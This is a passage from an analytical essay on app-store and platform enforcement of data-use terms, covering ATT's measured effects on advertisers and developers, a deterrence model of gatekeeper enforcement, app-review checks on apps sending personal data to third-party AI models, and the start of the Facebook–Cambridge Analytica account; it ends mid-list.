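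The share of all users who can be tracked is therefore a better measure of ATT, though advertising firms publish it less often. Even that share measures only the blocking of the IDFA, so a person with a zeroed IDFA counts as untrackable although a company may still recognise them by an email address or a device fingerprint. Apple is also changing ATT after a German competition case, according to Subscription Insider's *Apple to Change App Tracking Rules After German Probe*, so future opt-in rates may not be comparable with these.

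### What it cost advertisers and publishers

Advertisers pay more to reach people they can track. In Kraft and colleagues' American data, an ad slot in the same app sold for 51% more when it came with an IDFA. If a slot without one sells for $1, the average price was about $1.38 before ATT, when 74% of users were trackable. With 17% trackable, it was about $1.09, which is 21% less. The estimated loss in other countries ran from about 5% in Romania to 26% in Brazil.

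This calculation assumes that the price gap measured in February 2022 was the same before ATT. People who agree to tracking may also be worth more to advertisers for other reasons. *Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues* (2026) points out that earlier studies looked at restrictions on particular groups, such as iPhone users, and did not account for the industry adapting. As long as advertisers can track people on Android, they can move their money there. If they couldn't track anyone anywhere, they would have fewer other places to spend it, and publishers might lose less.

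Meta had more to lose than most companies. If someone tapped an Instagram ad for shoes and bought a pair in the shoe company's app, the company could send Meta a record of the purchase with the buyer's IDFA, and Meta could match it to the ad. Advertisers used these matches to see which ads worked, and the matches helped Meta find similar buyers. For people who refused tracking, Meta had to use statistical estimates instead of purchase records.

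Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in advertising revenue in the year after the change, according to PPC Land. That forecast came from a company with a strong interest in the dispute, and it does not show how much of the revenue went to competitors. The Financial Times separately estimated a combined loss of around $10 billion for several large technology companies, a figure cited by Kollnig and colleagues. It also reported that companies had found the effect smaller than they feared. Meta's loss, whatever its size, was not permanent, and by late 2025 Mobile Dev Memo was explaining the company's "years-long recovery" from ATT.

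Aridor and colleagues used data on 2,442 advertisers to test how ATT affected advertising on Meta. They compared two kinds of campaign by the same advertiser. In one, Meta looks for people likely to buy, which requires data from the advertiser's website or app. In the other, it looks for people likely to click, and Meta can observe clicks itself. After ATT, the share of viewers who clicked on an ad fell by 37% in the campaigns aimed at buyers relative to those aimed at clickers.

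Meta counts clicks on its own services, so the fall cannot simply be a failure to measure sales. If Meta had been able to rebuild the missing data through fingerprinting or matched email addresses, its ads should have kept working about as well as before. Some tracking may have continued despite the written rules, but for Meta, the largest company affected, it did not make up for the data lost to the block.

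The researchers then followed online retailers for 18 months after ATT, comparing those that had relied heavily on Meta for customers with those that had not. The Meta-dependent shops moved some of their spending to Google but still lost revenue relative to the others. The 2024 draft put the gap at 39%. The published version gives a range of 8% to 40%, depending on the method, which is a good reason not to quote the higher figure alone. Smaller firms bore most of the loss, mainly because they won fewer new customers.

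These figures measure a gap between two groups of shops, not a loss to the economy, since some of the missing customers probably bought from a competitor that depended less on Meta. The comparison also assumes that nothing else in those 18 months hit the Meta-dependent shops harder, but shopping habits were changing quickly as the pandemic receded. One of the researchers works for Grips Intelligence, the analytics company that supplied part of the data. Still, even the low end of the range is a serious loss for a small shop.

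### What app developers did

Advertising companies predicted that ATT would badly damage the supply of apps. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues tested this in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (2023, last revised June 2026). They collected data on the apps in Apple's and Google's stores over the 18 months around ATT, and used Google's store to estimate what would have happened on Apple's without ATT.

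The number of apps in Apple's store dipped because fewer new apps arrived, rather than because existing ones left, and it quickly recovered. Developers used slightly less advertising software and slightly more software for payments and logins. In slides on the study, Cheyre reports these changes on a standard scale where 0.2 counts as small, and the largest, the fall in software for showing ads, was 0.16. The number of reviews and the average rating, the study's rough measures of how much people used and liked the apps, did not change meaningfully.

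Another prediction was that developers would start charging for apps they had funded with advertising. In *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization*, the economist Kesler tested this on more than 580,000 apps in Apple's store, again using Google's store as the comparison. In the earlier summary of the study, which first appeared in 2022, Kesler concluded that ATT "brings back paid apps", though the short-run effects were small.

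Kesler plays this down further in the July 2026 revision, which PPC Land describes in detail, calling the effects economically negligible. Between February and December 2021, ATT raised the share of apps with an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points and the share with in-app purchases by 0.104 points. That is about seven more apps with a price and ten more with in-app purchases per 10,000. The result for in-app purchases is also the weaker of the two, because the two stores were already diverging on this measure before ATT.

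User reviews do not clearly show that developers made up for lower ad prices by showing more ads. Kesler collected about 600,000 reviews in December 2021 and 854,000 in July 2025. Mentions of advertising peaked around the time of ATT and then declined, and one-star reviews that mentioned ads did not become more common during 2021.

Games may be an exception. *Is data privacy a losing game?* (Duch-Brown, Genakos and Lyu, 2026) compared the top 5,000 games on iPhones and Android in the United States from 2020 to 2023 and found that ATT raised the revenue of iPhone games. Developers earned more by redesigning what they sold inside their games and releasing more major updates, without raising prices. ATT also made the market more concentrated and reduced the number of new games.

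This need not contradict Kesler, who measured whether an app offers purchases, not how much it earns from them. A successful game that already sells extra lives or costumes can sell more of them without changing Kesler's measure. The finding on new games is harder to reconcile with the brief dip that Cheyre and colleagues report for the whole store. Popular games may be a harder market for a newcomer who depends on targeted ads to find players.

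### More identity-linked data, or more labels?

The prompt does not cover first-party data, which a company collects from people's use of its own services. This favours companies with a lot of it. Google can still see what people do on Search, YouTube, Maps and its other services, and UCLA Anderson Review, a business school publication, suggests that this breadth spared it the losses Meta suffered. In 2022, Kollnig and colleagues expected ATT to hurt small data brokers most, while large companies could still connect a person's activity across apps through logins and their own records.

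A small developer can also collect more first-party data, for example by asking users to create an account. Kesler's revision appears to show this happening on a large scale. It uses Apple's privacy labels, in which developers state what data an app collects and whether they link it to the user's identity. Among apps from the original sample still in the store in 2025, the share disclosing any data collection had risen from 16.9% to 40.9%, and the share disclosing identity-linked data had risen from 10.4% to 24.1%.

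Much of that rise probably came from more apps having labels. Apple has required them since December 2020, but only when a developer submits a new app or an update, so an old app can go without one for years. An app without a label discloses nothing about the data it collects. According to PPC Land, a minority of apps had a label in 2021, and 85% had one by 2025.

A rough estimate of this effect assumes that those figures hold for the apps Kesler followed, and that developers who added a label late collect the same kinds of data as those who added one early. If the share of apps with labels rose from 50% to 85%, the share disclosing identity-linked data would have risen from 10.4% to 17.7% without any app changing its behaviour. That increase is about half the observed rise. If only 37% of the apps had labels at the start, wider coverage would account for nearly all of the observed rise.

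Among apps that disclosed any data collection, the share disclosing identity-linked data fell from about 62% at the start to about 59% in 2025. This share should have risen if existing apps had responded to ATT by turning to data on identified users.

Other counts of the labels also show little growth in the share of apps disclosing identity-linked data. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) followed more than 1.6 million apps from July 2021 to October 2022. By the end, 70.1% had a label, mostly because new apps arrived with one, and 38.1% of the labelled apps disclosed identity-linked data. *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) found that 37% of 955,000 labelled apps did so. In Kesler's data for July 2025, the share was also 37% among apps outside the original sample, most of which arrived after ATT. This comparison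 would miss a shift in the first months after ATT, but it should reveal a large and continuing one.

Apps seem to collect somewhat more than they used to. In the longitudinal study, hardly any developers changed an existing label, but those who did mostly reported more collection than before. Kesler also found that in 2025, 37% of the newer apps disclosed identity-linked data, compared with 25% of those in the original sample. Label coverage could explain even this gap, since it would disappear if only about two-thirds of the older apps had a label.

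A change in what the newer apps disclose is harder to explain away. They report identity-linked data at higher rates than older apps, which more often report data that they do not link to a person. The increase comes from contact information such as names and email addresses. Wider coverage should have raised both kinds of disclosure. Cheyre and colleagues also found a small increase in login software, which fits the same pattern.

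ATT is a plausible cause but not the only one. More apps now sell subscriptions, which often require an account. Kesler compares prices with those in Google's store but has no such comparison for the labels. Developers write the labels themselves and often get them wrong. Kesler and colleagues found that about 40% of the apps in their two-store study passed on an advertising identifier that their labels did not disclose.

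If developers really are shifting to contact information, they are moving from the data ATT controls best to the data it controls worst, because only a written rule stops them from matching email addresses with another company's records.

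## Testing whether a gatekeeper can enforce a given term

Apple's ATT stopped apps from sending out the IDFA without permission, which years of data protection law had failed to do. This worked because Apple could withhold the data. Apple struggled when it had to catch offenders instead, so ATT does not show that gatekeepers are better enforcers than regulators. Anyone who wants a gatekeeper to enforce a data-use term should therefore ask whether it can block the forbidden conduct and, if not, how likely it is to notice a breach.

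### Why the two records are hard to compare

Studies of the GDPR and of ATT have measured different things. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of studies of the law, found that researchers had studied fines more than any other empirical issue. But the number of fines can rise without companies changing their conduct. The studies of conduct mostly counted trackers on websites, while the clearest result for ATT concerns a single identifier in apps.

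ATT also enforced a duty that EU and British law already imposed. Kollnig and colleagues point out that advertising companies had known since April 2016 that stricter rules were coming. They add that new privacy laws were partly why companies built stronger privacy protections into everyday technology. If that is true of Apple, the GDPR helped bring about ATT.

The largest difference is that Apple controlled the IDFA and could stop supplying it. A regulator can't cut off the supply of personal data in this way, and has to enforce the GDPR across almost everything organisations do with personal data, including data they already hold.

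Kollnig and colleagues find it worrying that a private company seems to have changed data protection in apps more than regulators had in many years, and they blame weak enforcement of the GDPR. Their tests support this for the IDFA, but provide much less evidence about terms that a gatekeeper can enforce only by catching violators. For those terms, ATT's ban on fingerprinting is the better guide.

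### Why detection decides the result

The standard theory of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. As Huang explains in a University of Chicago dissertation, Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), written when the GDPR was still a proposal, gives the example of a 1% chance of a €1 million fine, which costs a company €10,000 on average. It adds that even the full €1 million would not deter a firm with billions in profit.

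A hypothetical app company earns €100 million a year from a practice that both the law and an app store forbid. A regulator has a 20% chance of fining it €300 million after five years. The expected fine is €60 million, but by then the company has earned €500 million.

Suppose instead that only the app store enforces the rule. The store checks the app every quarter and removes it after finding a breach. Removal ends the practice and costs the company €60 million in other business. That loss equals the expected fine, so any difference in the result must come from how soon the store finds the breach.

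The company earns €25 million a quarter until the store finds the breach. If the store has a 50% chance of finding it each quarter, detection takes two quarters on average, and the company earns €50 million. If the chance is 5%, detection takes an average of 20 quarters, or five years, and the company earns €500 million again.

| Enforcement | Expected gain from the practice | Expected penalty | Expected profit |
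|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator: 20% chance of a €300 million fine after five years | €500 million | €60 million | €440 million |
| Gatekeeper: 50% chance of detection per quarter | €50 million | €60 million | −€10 million |
| Gatekeeper: 5% chance of detection per quarter | €500 million | €60 million | €440 million |

A gatekeeper that rarely notices breaches is no better here than a slow regulator. To make the practice unprofitable, it needs about a 42% chance of noticing a breach each quarter.

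In Becker's basic model, a higher penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection. Making up for it is harder here because detection also cuts off the income. Starting from a 5% chance of detection, doubling the cost of removal to €120 million would still leave the company €380 million, while doubling the chance of detection to 10% would leave it €190 million. A fine alone could deter the company, but it would have to be €2.5 billion, which the GDPR's 4% limit allows only for companies with a turnover of at least €62.5 billion.

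A regulator that stopped the practice after six months would also limit the gain to €50 million. The Garante acted faster than that against OpenAI, but regulators have to choose their cases. Interviews with case officers at the ICO, the British regulator, showed that limited resources affected its priorities and its preference for cooperation over confrontation, according to the review of GDPR studies.

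The example leaves out that companies may obey the law for reasons other than fear of a penalty, and that some break it because they do not understand it. For those companies, *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* suggests information may work better than punishment. The example also holds the chance of detection constant, but a company that learns how the gatekeeper looks for breaches can get better at hiding them.

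### Five conditions for enforcement

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. The gatekeepers in that article, such as accountants and lawyers, can disrupt wrongdoing by withholding their cooperation. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, extended the idea to large companies that police their business partners because a regulator tells them to, such as Facebook, which has had to monitor app developers' privacy safeguards.

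Apple chose to introduce ATT, and most data-use terms for AI are also rules that companies set themselves, so the theory needs some adapting. Together with the calculation above, it gives five conditions.

**The gatekeeper controls the data or access itself.** If it can withhold what the developer needs, it does not have to detect violations. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) treats this as a separate kind of gatekeeping, in which technology determines what people can do. The idea is best known from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who also feared that heavy-handed changes to technology would disrupt legitimate uses.

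**The gatekeeper can see breaches.** Van Loo argues for enlisting large companies mainly because they already know more about their business partners than a regulator does, and have more staff. Goldman Sachs had about 950 compliance employees in 2016, while the American consumer finance regulator had 416 people to examine Goldman and many other large banks.

A gatekeeper can know a partner well and still be unable to check its work. Van Loo notes that banks found it extremely difficult to monitor outside suppliers of complex AI services, such as chatbots. Developers may also hide information from a gatekeeper that competes with them. Van Loo gives the example of Amazon, which is notorious for studying the businesses it hires and then taking over their work. A developer risks less by opening its servers to a regulator, because the regulator will not compete with it.

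**The developer has no good alternative channel.** Kraakman wanted gatekeepers who could prevent misconduct "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". The companies Van Loo describes can punish an offender mainly by refusing to do further business with it, which hurts less if the offender has many other partners. If the hypothetical app company could move most of its customers to another store, removal might cost it €10 million instead of €60 million, and it could continue the practice there. Huang adds that when gatekeepers compete, one may tighten its checks mainly to send wrongdoers to the others.

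**The term defines a breach clearly.** Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who know a client well enough to judge complicated conduct. A gatekeeper with thousands of developers can hardly know them all that well, so it needs a rule simple enough for a bouncer to apply.

An unclear rule also hurts innocent developers. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 developers break a term, and the gatekeeper's test catches half of them but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will accuse 10 guilty developers and about 20 innocent ones. A gatekeeper that cannot tell them apart may turn away whole groups. According to Huang, banks have done this by leaving Caribbean countries to avoid serving money launderers. Hamdani (2003) warns in *Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers who face liability will charge more, and that the higher price may drive away only the law-abiding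 clients.

Laidlaw (2010) objects in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that definitions like Kraakman's focus on the misconduct of the people a gatekeeper controls and neglect their rights. The objection matters more when a company enforces its own rules. Van Loo expects American courts to do little to check private enforcers, so a developer who loses access by mistake may have little recourse.

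**The gatekeeper gains from enforcing.** Under Kraakman's criteria, which Zittrain quotes, one reason to impose liability on a gatekeeper is that it lacks an incentive to enforce. A voluntary gatekeeper, which enforces its own terms, may face no such liability, so it needs a business reason to act. If the app store in the example removed the app only half the times it found a breach, a 50% chance of detection would become a 25% chance of removal. The company behind the app would earn €100 million on average and keep €40 million after the penalty.

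Van Loo expects large companies to be more independent than auditors, because an auditor's income comes from the client it is supposed to check, while a large company pays its suppliers or gives them access to customers. This argument only partly applies to app stores. Apple takes a share of what developers earn through its store, so it loses money when it removes a successful app. Tuch's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) lists financial dependence among the recognised weaknesses of gatekeepers.

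The law can supply a missing incentive. *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) describes American laws that make large companies liable when they fail to police others. But a company that acts only to avoid liability may police others just for show. In one American lawsuit, a health care company had sent its telemarketer written reprimands, and the company's representative then explained privately that they were there "so nobody can say that I never told them lol".

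Tuch argues that gatekeeper liability is worth having only if adding it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than alternatives such as punishing the wrongdoers directly, which is very hard to establish. Van Loo admits that the largest companies were untested as enforcers in 2020. By contrast, one study had found that more frequent government inspections cut factories' pollution by about 3%. Later research on ATT offers little support for the kind of monitoring Van Loo describes.

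### How ATT scores

| Condition | Block on the IDFA | Ban on fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| Control of data or access | Yes: the phone supplies the number | Partly: Apple can remove an app, but apps need many of the same details for ordinary purposes |
| Sight of breaches | Not needed | Poor: companies can build the identifier on their own servers |
| No good alternative channel | Yes: no other source for the number, though substitutes exist | Mostly: few other ways to offer an iPhone app outside the EU and Japan |
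| Clear definition | Yes: the phone records whether the user agreed | Clear in principle, but it depends on the purpose for which someone uses the data |
| Gain from enforcing | Yes: it supports Apple's reputation for privacy and costs little per app | Mixed: investigations take work, and removing a popular app loses revenue |

The fingerprinting rule forbids developers from deriving data from a device "for the purpose of uniquely identifying it". In the tests by Kollnig and colleagues, 90.1% of the updated apps sent the phone's language and region setting, 86.9% sent its operating system version, and 20.2% sent the name of its mobile network. A reviewer who sees only these transmissions cannot know whether anyone uses the data to identify the phone.

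Apple has a strong sanction against fingerprinting, so the rule's main weakness is detection, as with the gatekeeper in the example that has a 5% chance of catching a violation. Removing apps would also have penalized Umeng only indirectly, because the apps that used its identifier belonged to other developers, who may not have known what its software did.

The table illustrates the five conditions but cannot confirm them, because they are partly based on ATT. Terms for AI are a better test because they come from different companies and concern different data.

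### A test for other terms

The same questions apply to any data-use term, but the answers should not be added up. If the answer to the first question is clearly yes, the gatekeeper can largely enforce the term, although developers may still look for a substitute for the blocked data. Otherwise, a no to the second question outweighs any yes answers to the later ones, because a gatekeeper cannot punish breaches it never finds. The remaining answers show how much a sanction would hurt, whether it would affect the right developers and whether the gatekeeper would use it.

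| Condition | Question to ask about the term | Yes, partly or no |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Can the gatekeeper withhold the data or access without doing too much harm to honest developers? | |
| Sight | If a tester secretly committed ten breaches, would the gatekeeper find at least half of them within three months? | |
| Alternatives | Would a developer who lost access also lose most of the income from the forbidden practice? | |
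| Definition | Would two reviewers with the same evidence usually agree on whether a developer had broken the term? | |
| Gain | Would the gatekeeper still enforce the term against one of its most profitable developers? | |

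## Checking in app review what apps send to AI models

Apple requires an iPhone app to get the user's permission before it sends personal data to another company's AI model. Reviewers can check that the app requests permission, but they usually can't check that it withholds the data if the user refuses, because the data may pass through the developer's own server before it reaches the model.

### What Apple and Google require

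Apple's rule is in guideline 5.1.2(i), next to the requirement to use the ATT prompt. The guideline already required permission to share personal data with third parties when Apple added the words "including with third-party AI". Sifaoui (2025), in *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*, recorded the new text on 14 November 2025 for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in companies' terms. Apple described the addition as a clarification in its list of changes, which 9to5Mac reproduced. Developers' formal duties therefore changed little, but the new wording made it explicit that they apply to sharing data with AI companies.

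Other guidelines limit what developers may do with data after the user agrees to share it. Apple lets developers share app data with third parties only to improve the app or to serve advertising, and forbids them to reuse it for a new purpose without further consent. A developer who let an AI company train its general-purpose models on users' messages would probably break these rules. The developer's privacy policy must also confirm that every company receiving the data gives it "the same or equal protection". Apps in the App Store's Kids Category may not send personally identifiable information to third parties, even with permission.

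Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, has a similar rule. Its *User Data* policy makes developers responsible for what third-party AI services do with data from their apps, and the requirements on limited use, disclosure and consent all apply.

Google announced this on 15 July 2026. The email to developers containing the statement is undated, but Google's *Policy Deadlines* page gives that announcement date for other changes in the same email, and Google's *Preview* (2026) of one of those changes calls them the July 2026 updates. The previous changes, announced on 15 April (Google, 2026), did not mention AI. Like Apple, Google called its statement a clarification. It set no deadline and told developers that its enforcement standards remained the same.

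Apple's and Google's rules differ slightly. Suppose a journal app has a button that summarises the day's entry using another company's model. On an iPhone, the app must name that company and get permission before sending the entry. On Android, Google's full policy requires disclosure and consent inside the app only if the user might not reasonably expect the data to be shared, and a developer could argue that anyone who presses the button expects it. However, Google states more explicitly than Apple that the developer remains responsible when data goes through a server before reaching a third party.

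### What counts as third-party AI

Cult of Mac's *New Apple rules keep apps from sending data to third-party AI* objected that Apple had not said which technologies count as AI. The term could cover anything from a large language model in the cloud to a simple machine learning feature on the phone.

The guideline requires permission for sharing personal data with any third party, so a developer gains nothing by arguing that another company's product is not AI. The requirement does not apply to a feature that runs entirely on the phone, because it shares no data.

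"Third party" and "personal data" are harder to define. A developer who runs a freely downloadable model on rented servers has no AI company to name as the third party, although the servers' owner holds the data. A chemistry question may contain no personal data, but a user can also ask the same app about a divorce. The developer cannot know in advance what users will type, so it is safest to ask their permission before they send the first message.

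Apple's own AI may fall outside the rule. Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers* describes a developer preview that lets any app bring its content and actions into Siri AI, the company's new assistant. Apple is a third party to the developer, but it may have meant "third party" to cover only other companies. Until Apple publishes the terms and usage policies it has promised for these features, developers cannot be sure whether sharing content with Siri AI requires the same permission as sharing it with OpenAI.

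When Apple revised the guideline, Cult of Mac and Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data* both pointed out that the new Siri was expected to rely partly on Google's Gemini models. An app that uses Gemini directly has to ask permission. Treating Siri differently could be justified, because Google need never receive the data if Apple runs the model on servers it controls. But Apple would then be deciding how its rule applies to its own product, which raises the problem of self-preferencing (a gatekeeper treating its own products better than those of rivals that depend on it).

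### From declaration to resubmission

A developer whose app uses AI goes through Apple's check like this:

1. The developer fills in the app's privacy label, links to a privacy policy and describes new features in notes for the reviewers. Apple rejects generic descriptions.
2. A reviewer tries the app on an iPhone or iPad.
3. If the app seems to send personal data to an AI company without permission, the reviewer rejects it.
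4. The developer adds or improves a permission screen, or replies that the app does not use third-party AI.
5. The developer resubmits the app and waits for another review.

*My App Review Rejection*, a post on Apple's developer forum, quotes one of these rejections. Before sending personal data, the app must disclose what it will send and to whom, and get the user's permission. The privacy policy must also describe the sharing, but Apple does not accept a privacy policy or terms of service on their own. The Norwegian regulator took a similar view of Grindr's privacy policy.

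The journal app could show a screen explaining that it sends the entry's text to OpenAI to be summarized, with buttons to allow or refuse. That would seem to satisfy Apple if the privacy policy matched the screen.

The same notice invites developers to reply to confirm this if their app does not send user data to a third-party AI service. This is fair to developers whose AI features run on the phone, but a dishonest developer can send the same reply, and the reviewer may have no way to disprove it.

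Developers who believe they have complied can also get stuck. In *iOS App Review*, the developer of Tenkobo, an app that uses Gemini, recounts that Apple kept rejecting it for the same reason after the developer had added fuller disclosures and a control that stops data from going to Gemini without the user's consent. The developer sent pictures, then a video of the feature Apple was asking for, but could not find out what was missing.

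Other developers describe similar trouble with other guidelines. In *My app rejected under Guideline 5.6 for “Developer Code of Conduct”*, a developer complains that Apple rejected an app for hidden features without identifying any. The developer suspected an automated check because the review was so quick, but could not confirm it. In *App Review*, another developer reports sending everything Apple had requested on 12 October 2026, including a screen recording. Thirteen days later the app was still waiting, although Apple had twice approved a faster review.

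These accounts come only from developers, and those whose apps pass have little reason to post, so the accounts cannot show how often Apple makes mistakes. But a reviewer who sends the same text after every attempt gives an honest developer little help in fixing the problem, and each attempt can take days or weeks.

### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer who uses the app sees its screens. A tester who also records the phone's internet traffic can see what data leaves the phone and which address receives it. Neither can see what the developer's server then does with the data.

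Developers have a good reason to send AI requests through their own servers. An app that contacts a model provider directly usually has to contain the developer's access key, which someone could extract and use at the developer's expense. The same arrangement hides the model provider from anyone testing the app:

| Breach | Visible on the screen? | Visible in the phone's traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| The app never asks permission | Yes, if the AI feature is obvious | Only if the app contacts the AI company directly |
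| The user refuses, but the app sends the data anyway | Only if the AI feature still works | Only if the app contacts the AI company directly |
| The app names one AI company but uses another | No | Only if the app contacts the AI company directly |
| The developer's server adds stored information about the user to the request | No | No |
| The AI company uses the data for a purpose the user did not agree to | No | No |

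Tenkobo's developer, for example, says the app passes each user's choice to the company's servers. A reviewer can see the control on the screen, but not whether the servers act on the user's choice.

Traffic tests would still catch many careless developers, and *AVP-Inspect* shows that they can run automatically. The researchers built a device that controls Apple's Vision Pro headset as a Bluetooth mouse would. It clicked through each app for up to 20 minutes while a computer compared the data leaving the headset with what the developer had declared. In a trial on 50 apps, the system found 151 of the 157 violations the researchers had found by hand.

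The device triggered 1,276 different requests when the apps were in use, compared with 405 when the researchers left them open and untouched for the same length of time. An AI feature is especially easy to miss in an untouched app because it often sends nothing until someone types a question.

Apple could run such tests more easily than outsiders, since it controls the device. The rejection notices that developers have quoted do not mention network traffic.

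A developer whose server handles the AI requests can also switch to another model provider after the app passes review, without submitting a new version. In October 2026, Apple gave its ban on apps that change after approval a separate guideline, according to *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026). Apple's main concern was "nudify" apps, which use AI to create fake nude images of real people. The Tech Transparency Project had identified dozens of them in the App Store in January, and in April it found that the store's search suggestions and ads were directing people to such apps.

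Apple blames developers who hide harmful features until an app has passed review, and says it terminated more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse last year. That figure leaves out offenders Apple missed. Nudify apps are also easier to catch than apps that secretly switch AI companies, because anyone who opens a nudify app can see what it does.

Google can require some developers to provide information that testing cannot. If an app contains third-party code designed to collect personal data by default, Google can give the developer two weeks to prove that the app's disclosure and consent comply with the policy. An app that sends messages to a model through a server may not contain any such code. But a store could extend the requirement to these apps by asking for the part of the server's code that checks consent, along with records of some test requests. The developer would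 choose what to hand over, so this would work better against carelessness than against fraud.

### How accurate developers' declarations are

When reviewers cannot see a breach, they rely on what developers declare. The Vision Pro study is the best recent evidence on how reliable those declarations are, though it did not look specifically at data sent to AI models.

*AVP-Inspect* tested 324 apps, of which 247 sent data during the test. In 188 of those, or about three-quarters, at least one data flow did not match the developer's declarations. Apple reproduced the findings after the researchers reported them.

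Only 84 of the apps had a privacy manifest, the file meant to help Apple check an app during review. The researchers found violations in 41 of these. In 23 cases the developer falsely denied tracking, and in the other 18 left something out. All 84 manifests gave reasons for using certain functions of the device, but only 30 listed the types of data the app collected. The researchers concluded that most developers treat the manifest as a formality.

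Privacy labels were no more reliable. 64 apps sent data that, according to their labels, they did not collect. Of the 212 apps whose privacy policies could be analysed, 81 had a policy that attributed some data collection to the wrong company, often the developer instead of an outside firm. This is a bad sign for Apple's AI rule, which requires developers to specify who receives the data.

Many of these errors may be unintentional. Only 9.1% of the omissions in privacy policies concerned data that the developer's own company collected. The rest concerned data that went to other companies, often through ready-made software built into the app. The researchers contacted 119 developers, and ten replied. Four of the ten had based their declarations on the software supplier's documentation, and four disputed the findings or how the researchers had classified the data. Developers who use an AI company's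 model are in a similar position, because they can read the company's terms but can hardly inspect what it does with the data.

The figures may not apply exactly to iPhones, which have far more apps and users. The researchers counted any undisclosed flow of personal data as a violation, including technical details such as the operating system version. Failing to disclose that an app sends the operating system version is less worrying than secretly sending a user's diary to an AI company. But 20 minutes of testing will have missed some violations, and the researchers could not see what the developers' servers passed on.

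Stores could ask for more declarations, and developers might not object. In *Uncovering Relationships between Android Developers, User Privacy, and Developer Willingness*, Berke, Tuncay and colleagues (2026) asked 246 Android developers about a hypothetical change in which developers would declare why their apps use functions that can help fingerprint a phone, much as Apple already requires. Of those surveyed, 89% supported the change in some form, but only 41.5% wanted Google to make it compulsory. About 48% preferred an optional version that rewarded apps with a privacy badge and a higher ranking in the store.

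Developers who used fingerprinting were six times more likely to support the change, which surprised the researchers. These developers may care about privacy more than their apps suggest, or they may expect a declaration to have little effect on them. The researchers can't tell which from the survey, because they asked developers whether they supported the change, not whether they would fill in the declaration truthfully. The researchers also work for Google and recruited participants from developer panels set up for the company, which could have made the answers more favourable.

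In open comments, developers questioned whether others would comply and whether Google would enforce the requirement. Some could not have answered accurately. When asked whether their own software fingerprinted users, 17.9% said it did so only through third-party code, and another 4.5% were not sure.

In the compulsory version, a function would stop working if the developer had not declared a purpose. This would block developers who declare nothing, but one who declared a false purpose would still get the data. Apple's AI rule lacks even this technical block, because an app can send a message over the internet without a declaration.

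### How the rule differs from ATT

An app that never shows the App Tracking Transparency (ATT) prompt receives an advertising identifier (IDFA) of all zeros, but an app that never asks permission to send data to an AI model can still send everything the user types. The two requests may look much alike to a user, because both appear inside the app and let the user refuse.

Developers also design their own permission screens for AI, whereas Apple supplies the ATT prompt. They can therefore make "allow" more prominent than "refuse", and users have to look in each app for a way to withdraw consent. Apple could supply a standard prompt for AI too and store the answers. This would make the wording fairer and a missing prompt easier to spot, but it would not stop a developer's server from ignoring a refusal.

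Technical blocks can limit what an app can send to AI models by limiting the data it receives. From 27 January 2027, Google will require apps that do not need a user's whole address book to use a contact picker, which gives the app only the contacts that the user selects. Apple plans stricter controls on Mac apps that can read a user's entire disk, and cites AI agents as one reason. These controls do not protect messages typed into the app itself, which the app must read to work.

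The five conditions for enforcement give this result for Apple's rule:

| Condition | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Partly | The phone can withhold contacts, photos and location, but not what the user types into the app |
| Sight | Partly | Reviewers can notice a missing permission screen, but not what happens on a server |
| Alternatives | Partly | Apple applies the rule to apps from rival marketplaces too, but a chatbot can also run as a website |
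| Definition | Partly | The notice lists what an app must do, but "third party" is unclear in some cases |
| Gain | Partly | The rule supports Apple's reputation for privacy, but removing a popular AI app would cost it revenue |

Enforcement depends most on whether reviewers can see a breach, and some breaches are easier to see than others. If a tester submitted ten apps with an obvious chatbot and no permission screen, Apple might well reject most of them. If the apps instead showed a proper permission screen but their servers ignored every refusal, Apple would probably approve them all. The rule is therefore more likely to increase the number of apps that ask permission than to stop a developer determined to send the data.

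No study has yet measured the rule's effect, such as whether more apps now ask permission or send less data to AI companies. A researcher could compare versions of the same apps from before and after November 2025, as Kollnig and colleagues did for ATT, and record how many ask before sending anything to an AI service. A harder test would be to refuse permission and record what the app sends next. Even this test would cover only apps that contact an AI company directly. For other apps, the researcher would need access to the developers' servers, or records that the developers agreed to share.

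## Policing what AI developers do with user data from an API

A data platform has an advantage over an app store because it holds the data and can decide how much to release. But once a developer has a copy, the platform cannot see what happens on the developer's servers any better than an app reviewer can. In the best-known failure, Facebook users' data ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, although the developer who supplied it had agreed not to sell it.

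### How the data left Facebook

On paper, Facebook had strict rules on what developers could do with user data. From at least 2012, its Platform Policy forbade them to sell the data or pass it to anyone who intended to profit from it, according to the *Complaint* (2019) filed against the company by the SEC, the American securities regulator. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) adds that developers could not give advertising networks or data brokers even anonymous or derived data. Facebook settled the Department of Justice's case without admitting or denying the allegations.

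The data reached Cambridge Analytica like this:

1. In November 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, created a Facebook app for academic work and accepted the policy.
2. In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps would lose access to data about their users' friends. New apps lost it immediately, but existing ones kept it for a year. This made Kogan an appealing partner for Cambridge Analytica, according to the FTC's *Complaint* (2019) against the consultancy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the American consumer protection agency.
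3. In May 2014 Kogan asked to keep the wider access for longer. Britain's ICO (2020) found that Facebook refused because the request would have breached its terms, but left the app running.
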